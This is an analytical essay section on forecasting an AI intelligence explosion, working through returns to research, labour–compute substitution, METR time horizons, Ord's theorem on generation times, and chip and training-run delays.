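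Filtering the runs in this way changes the weight on every uncertain quantity at once, so it cannot show what difficulty alone does. A simplified version of the model makes this easier to see. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published nine months before the latest revision, AI systems do a fraction f of research tasks and humans do the rest. With a as the exponent on labour, software efficiency follows

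dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^a·C^ζ·A^(1 − β).

Here L is human labour, and the exponent ζ measures how much computing power helps. As f rises, people concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI systems do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour as it would without AI. The model assumes that AI systems finish their tasks quickly enough not to delay anyone.

The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C·A, increases. If E is the effective compute at which AI systems do half of the tasks, and v sets the steepness of the curve, then

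1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C·A/E)^v.

Once C·A is far above E, the labour term grows as A^(av). With fixed numbers of people and computers, the growth exponent is then 1 + av − β, so a singularity requires β < av. AI systems never take over every task in this model, but the condition has the same form as after a full handover.

Suppose a is 0.5 and v is 2, so av is 1, and software is improving 2.7-fold a year when AI systems do half of the tasks. With people and computers held constant from that point, the singularity comes 2.6 years later if β is 0.5, 6.8 years later if β is 0.8, 13.9 years later if β is 0.9, and never if β is 1. These values are illustrative, but the forecasts include growth in computing power, which makes large gains come sooner in every case.

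A different parameter moves the date almost as easily. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the AI Futures model to distinguish two kinds of research taste, meaning skill at judging experiments. The first is the ability to predict whether a small experiment's result will hold at large scale, which developers can check and train for. The second is the ability to tell whether a better test score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check. If both improve as fast as research taste does in the original model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. β is the same in both cases, and the twenty-month difference comes from how well AI systems help with research.

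Some evidence supports treating the two skills differently. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### When labour cannot replace computing power

Forethought's formula makes research effort proportional to L^α·C^(1 − α), which assumes that a company can always make up for a shortage of computers with enough additional labour. This assumption affects the results more than its place in the equations suggests. The main rival assumption is that additional labour cannot always make up for the shortage. A million researchers sharing computing power for a hundred experiments may learn little more than a thousand researchers would with the same computing power.

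Economists describe the possibilities between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The general formula is

I = (α·L^ρ + (1 − α)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L and C both equal 1 at the start. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into Forethought's.

Take σ = 0.5 and give labour and computing power equal weight, so that α is 0.5 and ρ is −1. If labour increases a thousandfold and the stock of computers stays fixed, research effort becomes

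I = 1/(0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.5005 = 1.998.

Multiplying labour by a thousand therefore almost doubles research effort, and infinite labour would exactly double it. With equal weights and any σ below 1, infinite labour would multiply research effort by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Effort with a thousand times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
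| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

With a fixed stock of computers, any σ below 1 rules out a singularity. Research effort then has an upper limit, so if research keeps getting harder, progress eventually slows. But a σ of 0.99 would put that limit at 2^99, too high to affect a forecast.

The result also depends on what counts as computing power. If software that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs grow in proportion to A. Research effort then grows in proportion to A too, whatever the value of σ, and a singularity requires only that β be below λ. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If that is fully true, the bottleneck disappears from the mathematics. The bottleneck remains if useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current models and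 those models keep growing.

### Evidence on the bottleneck

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research computing as the input, their estimate was well above 1, so labour could replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, it was close to zero. The same data therefore support either an explosion or a hard limit, depending on whether researchers need frontier-scale experiments.

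In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted, as Forethought notes, that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or about 3.3 doublings. In the run with an r of 1.2, acceleration lasts for about six doublings, so at the median the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. They differ much more about the cases with a high r.

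METR's assessment of Anthropic provides newer evidence, because AI labour grew quickly there while the growth of training compute did not speed up. If half of progress normally comes from software and AI raised the overall pace 1.7-fold, software progress must have become 2.4 times as fast, because the average of 1 and 2.4 is 1.7. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double research effort. A 2.4-fold speed-up would require a σ of at least 0.56.

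This calculation also shows why a 1.7-fold acceleration takes much more than 1.7 times the labour. Linch (2026) makes the same point without the algebra in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. With σ at 1, equal weights and no parallel penalty, labour would have to increase almost sixfold.

The evidence is less certain than the calculation suggests. Even a σ of 0.5 would fit the low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3 times. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret what they saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck that takes effect only at five or ten times the old pace would not yet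 be visible at twice the old pace.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting an earlier handover but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI systems provide more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI systems. METR's evidence made the first link look much stronger to Davidson and the third a bit stronger. On the second, the evidence counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it hardly tests the more plausible view that a fixed stock of computers would limit progress to several times today's pace.

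Algorithms whose benefits grow with scale may also slow research on a fixed stock of computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this effect is real but probably small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of their models changes little in that time. Davidson is guessing how the companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

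### Time horizons measure output

The best-known measure of recent progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original dataset had shown a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

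The doubling time of horizons measures research output. Finding r also requires knowing how fast research input grew. The growth figures from the previous two sections give very different values of r when combined with the same 3.6-month doubling time.

| Research input | Doubling time of input (months) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Computing power for training leading models | 5.2 | 1.4 |
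| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent on coding assistants | 0.9 | 0.25 |

None of these inputs is the right one by itself, and an r of 2.7 and an r of 0.25 lead to opposite forecasts. The calculation also assumes that research output doubles whenever the time horizon doubles, which nobody has shown. If output rose only as the square root of the horizon, each r in the table would be half as large.

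Companies had also been putting more computing power into reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth in that computing power at about tenfold a year, also a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that time horizons would return to a slower pace of growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up too much of computing budgets to keep growing so fast. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. But if the argument about budgets is right, some of the fast growth in horizons came from fast growth in computing power, and r is lower than the horizons alone would suggest.

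The doubling time itself seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

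The forecast date of the handover depends on how long the horizon is as well as how fast it grows. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to full automation of coding. They therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

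A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at METR's pace. It would not affect r, because horizons in real work would still double every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, horizons in real work take longer than that to double, and the delay keeps growing.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, led the estimates of r for chess programs and other software described earlier. He expects much slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. In a discussion with Kokotajlo recorded on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%, which Patel rounds to about 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

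According to Erdil, they disagree most about whether better AI systems could keep accelerating research with a fixed pool of computers and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. In what Erdil means by an explosion, this loop runs for many orders of magnitude and delivers about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out but doesn't think the evidence justifies high confidence in it. In the equations above, such an explosion requires r to stay above 1 for many doublings, and σ to be near or above 1 unless better software reduces the compute that experiments need.

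The chance of an explosion before 2029 is the chance of a handover in time multiplied by the chance that the loop then sustains itself. Suppose, for illustration, that both forecasters gave the handover a 70% chance. Erdil's 20% would then imply a 29% chance that the loop sustains itself, and a figure of 50% for Kokotajlo would imply 71%. Both of these probabilities are compatible with estimates of r that range from well below 1 to well above it, like those in the previous section.

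Kokotajlo's case starts from companies fully automating AI research, which he considers slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects that progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and that limitations of current systems, such as their need for large amounts of data, would disappear relatively quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar date by extrapolation. If the acceleration that METR observed at Anthropic compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the acceleration compounds.

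An early handover would speed up progress even if Erdil is right about the loop. In an earlier version of the post on METR's report, Davidson estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster without any further acceleration. At that pace, three years of ordinary progress would take 12 to 18 months, and ten years' worth would take between three and five years instead of Erdil's six months.

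## Delays that faster researchers cannot shorten

Even if gains in AI research compound, each gain must go through a physical process, such as a training run or building a chip factory, before it can speed up the next round of research. These delays are central to Ord's August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions. If they cannot shrink towards zero, there is no singularity, no matter how large the gains are or how easy the research is.

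### Generation time and doubling time

Generation time is the calendar time for one full turn of the loop in which one generation of machines produces the next. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Doubling time combines the length of a turn with the size of the gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(new level / old level).

A loop that doubles its output every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its output every two seconds, but half the generation time. In Yudkowsky's series, each generation is exactly one doubling, so doubling time and generation time are equal.

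They differ when the gain per turn keeps growing. Suppose each turn takes a year and adds A² to the level A, which starts at 1.

| Turns completed (one a year) | Level | Doubling time during the last turn (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 0.09 |

The doubling time falls towards zero, but the level is finite at every date because only a finite number of turns have taken place by then. The smooth equation with the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise process has reached only 2.

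### The theorem

Ord proves that a process that improves in steps of any length has a singularity if and only if its generation times have a finite sum and its gains add up without bound. Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the level can never rise by more than that sum, even after infinitely many generations. A singularity therefore requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite sum.

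Now suppose that both conditions hold, and let T be the sum of all the generation times. Because the gains add up without bound, the process passes any given level, such as a trillion, after a finite number of turns, and those turns end before T. The process therefore passes every level before T.

Very large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies the level by 2^A, but there is no singularity because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. In the other, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, and there is a singularity even though each generation adds only 1/n to the level.

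Whether a process has a singularity can matter little in practice. If both processes start from a level of 1, the one without a singularity reaches 2,048 after 1.8 years, and three months later its level has 620 digits. The one with a singularity is at about 70 after fifty years and reaches 2,048 after 100.6 years, about four seconds before it becomes infinite.

In the research-cost model, doubling number n takes w(g/2)ⁿ years. Speed doubles each time, so the gains add up without bound. The theorem therefore gives the familiar condition for a singularity, that g must be below 2. This result changes only if something stops the generation time from shrinking.

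### What smooth equations hide

Smooth equations such as dS/dt = k·S^(2 − β) include no delay between one generation of machines and the next. The rate of improvement at each moment depends on the speed at that same moment, as if researchers moved onto faster machines the instant they thought of them.

Ignoring the delay in a feedback loop is often harmless, but a turn of the loop in AI research can take months or years. By contrast, when a microphone picks up the loudspeaker it is feeding, the sound grows in steps that each last about a tenth of a second at a distance of 30 metres. At shorter distances, people often cannot hear the steps.

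Ord shows that a smooth equation can include the delay if the rate of improvement depends on an earlier level:

dA/dt = F(A(t − d)),

where d is the delay and F is any rule for turning a level into a rate of improvement. With a fixed d, this equation has no singularity. For the first d years after the handover, the rate depends only on levels reached before the handover. Those are finite, so the level is still finite when the d years are over. The same argument then applies to the next d years, and so on.

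Without a delay, only a narrow range of cases produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. The double exponential that Kurzweil favoured is one of them. Ord argues that this kind of growth becomes the default once the generation time has a minimum.

### Adding a fixed delay to the research-cost model

Ord does not calculate how such a delay would affect research time per doubling, but the research-cost model needs only one more term. Let f now stand for the share of today's two-year doubling that faster thinking cannot shorten. Doubling n then takes 2(1 − f)(g/2)ⁿ years of research plus 2f years of waiting. For N doublings, the total is approximately

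(1 − f)·2/(1 − g/2) + 2fN.

The first term is the old date of the singularity multiplied by 1 − f. The second grows with every doubling, so there is no singularity if f is above zero. Growth is instead exponential, with a doubling time that approaches 2f years.

| Share of fixed delay (f) | Thousandfold gain, g = 1 (years) | Millionfold gain, g = 1 (years) | Millionfold gain, g = 1.5 (years) | Eventual doubling time |
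|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | zero (singularity) |
| 1% | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 1 week |
| 10% | 5.6 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 2.4 months |
| 50% | 12.0 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 1 year |

A fixed delay (f) of 1% removes the singularity but postpones a millionfold gain by less than five months. A fixed delay of 50% postpones it by 16 to 18 years and makes the difficulty of research (g) matter much less. Raising g from 1 to 1.5 doubles the time to a millionfold gain if there is no fixed delay, but adds only two years if the fixed delay is 50%.

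The formula is nearly exact if N is large and g is well below 2. It doesn't subtract the research time that still lies ahead after N doublings. With g at 1.9 and f at 10%, it gives 40 years for a millionfold gain, but the true figure is 27.

The table also assumes that the wait is the same at every doubling. If harder doublings need more test batches or more complicated factories, the wait could grow as well. Suppose that it grows by 14% per doubling, the historical increase in research effort for chips. Faster researchers can offset an increase of that size in the research needed, but not in the wait. With f at 10%, a millionfold gain would take 22 years instead of 8, and in the long run speed would rise roughly as the fifth power of time instead of exponentially.

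The delay may instead apply to each generation of machines rather than to each doubling. With f at 50%, every doubling includes a one-year wait. But suppose that researchers move onto new chips once a year, that each new generation contains everything they have learned by then, and that difficulty is constant. Their speed after each of the first five years would be 1.4, 2.3, 5.1, 31 and 1.2 million times human speed. A one-year delay therefore allows a millionfold gain in 22 years if it applies to each doubling, or in five if it applies to each generation.

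In the fifth year of this example, engineers would have to advance by fifteen doublings without building any of the chips in between. That seems very unlikely, because chipmakers learn a great deal from manufacturing each generation. Skipping ahead may be easier in software, where researchers can test many intermediate ideas in small experiments.

### How long a new chip takes

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. SemiWiki quotes its chairman and chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full production. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new manufacturing technology, building the capacity for it and increasing production "now takes five to seven years" in total.

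Wei's example was A14, a technology that TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. Compared with N2, the generation now entering mass production, A14 should fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10–15% faster at the same power. So even a generation that takes five years or more to develop can deliver much less than one doubling.

Spending more shortens these times only a little. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with $40.9 billion in 2025. According to TrendForce, Wei expected the 2026 spending to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. Wei said TSMC was trying to get equipment delivered sooner, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend* notes that the toolmakers are also short of capacity.

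Even after a factory is running, chips take time to make. TSMC doesn't publish how long a wafer spends in its factories, but in mid-2026 it held 87 days' worth of inventory. This is only a rough sign that making a chip takes months, because the figure includes raw materials and finished chips, and the start of N2 production had raised it.

None of these figures can be used directly as f. A five-year lead time can be longer than a two-year doubling because companies work on several generations at once. The equation with a delay is a better model. Suppose that difficulty is constant and that finished research takes three years to reach working chips. Chips already on their way at the handover continue to arrive at the old pace and gradually speed up the researchers. Computers then become a thousand times faster after 8.3 years and a million times faster after 9.5 years. With a five-year lag,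 this takes 10.3 and 12.2 years. Without any lag, the smooth model reaches infinity after 2.9 years.

A three-year lag delays a millionfold gain by more than six years, because the improvements have to feed back into research more than once. The delay is still less than 60 years, or three years for each of the twenty doublings, because researchers can work on many doublings while they wait.

Today's lead times could also be shorter. They reflect the speed of human builders and existing equipment suppliers, and robots might speed up both. TSMC already gets more chips out of its existing factories by raising productivity and converting equipment from an older generation to a newer one. Faster researchers could probably find more such improvements. But concrete still has to set and machines have to be shipped, so the wait is unlikely to fall in proportion to the researchers' speed.

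### Training runs

Of the feedback loops ranked in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, software has the shortest delays and chip production the longest. The main delay in software is training new models. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that training a leading model took about three months, while leading companies released new frontier models one to two years apart.

If every generation of AI researchers needed a three-month training run, there could be no singularity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's 2025 report on software that the runs need not stay that long. Companies choose the length of a run by weighing the benefits of a better model against those of an earlier one. If progress were very fast, a model would soon be out of date, so companies would have more reason to finish early.

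Better algorithms would let companies shorten training runs without giving up progress. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company's training run initially takes two months, and training then becomes 30 times more efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. If it could repeat this forever, the runs would take 2 months, 20 days, about a week and so on, for a total of three months. The training times would then meet Ord's Zeno condition, and retraining would delay the singularity without preventing it.

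Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By his median estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, training runs must also become half as long, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. With six doublings instead of five, acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters much more in an aggressive scenario where the pace doubles with every doubling of efficiency, because it raises the requirement from one doubling to two.

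This estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Davidson also made a spreadsheet model in which AI systems take over the research suddenly, while runs are still long. Half the computing power then goes to research and half to continuous retraining.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Singularity without retraining (months) | With retraining, first run 30 days (months) | With retraining, first run 100 days (months) |
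|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |

The rows start from different conditions, with software efficiency initially doubling every two to six weeks. Retraining more than triples the wait if the first training run takes 100 days, and makes it two to two and a half times as long if the run takes 30 days. The length of training runs at the handover can therefore move the date by almost a year, even if the returns to research are the same.

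The argument holds only if developers can keep shortening training runs without limit, by splitting the work among more computers or by doing less of it. Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if companies cannot run enough of the training in parallel. A model learns through a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last, so extra computers cannot do the later ones early. Eth and Davidson also concede that shortening every run might use up too much of the efficiency gain for progress to keep accelerating.

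Ord replies that training time would eventually reach a minimum, which would end the approach to a singularity. Eth and Davidson do not claim that companies could shorten runs forever, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A forecast depends on how low the minimum is. If every run took at least a week, but each produced a model with ten times the effective compute of the last, effective compute could double about every two days and grow ten-billionfold in ten weeks. Software would probably reach some other limit before the one-week minimum mattered much.

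Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could also avoid full training runs by using better prompts, better tools around a model, short rounds of additional training, and direct changes to parts of an existing model. Ord accepts that some of these cycles of improvement are very short. A model can redesign the software around it within seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. But the shortest cycles improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Ord expects a model that keeps rewriting its own tools to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself also improves.

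Experiments and data collection also have minimum times. Setting aside limits on computing power, more efficient software shortens many experiments, but it cannot speed up a test that has to wait for events in the outside world. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI systems first need data to master AI research. Davidson expects companies to overcome the problem by spending money, and some guesses already put data generation at about 20% of their computing power. Spending can buy more data, but it does not necessarily shorten the wait for data that is slow to collect.

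### Why measurements cannot settle the question

A sum of infinitely many generation times depends on generations nobody has observed. Ord therefore warns that returns measured over a finite range can neither establish nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth law.

In the model with a fixed delay, if g is 1 and f is 1%, the first five doublings take 2, 1.01, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.14 years. An observer would see each wait fall to close to half of the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series. The fixed delay of one week exceeds the research time only from the eighth doubling onwards, when computers are 128 times faster than at the start.

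Rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity will occur. Ord considers a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year and 80 million times higher after two, but it would never become infinite.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system's error rate on a fixed set of tasks falls to zero, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord similarly argues that a system with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like METR's but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

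Ord still treats measured returns as limited evidence. A singularity is somewhat more likely if r is above 1 and less likely if it is below, but forecasters should also look at how r is changing and how far generation times could fall. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. These reports would show whether training runs are getting shorter, as Eth and Davidson's argument requires, but not how short they could get.

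### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, human research sets the pace and growth is exponential. As AI systems take over, generation times shrink and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times approach their minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the technology nears its limits and levels off. This assumes that every generation brings the same percentage gain. If each brought only the same absolute gain, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear.

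The third phase could be dangerous even without further acceleration. If AI systems made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord worries that safety research, decisions within companies and society's ability to respond would not speed up as much.

The gap between competitors would also widen. At today's two-year doubling time, a company with a six-month lead has computers 1.2 times as fast as its rival's. With f at 10%, the doubling time eventually falls to 2.4 months, and the same lead makes the company's computers 5.7 times as fast.
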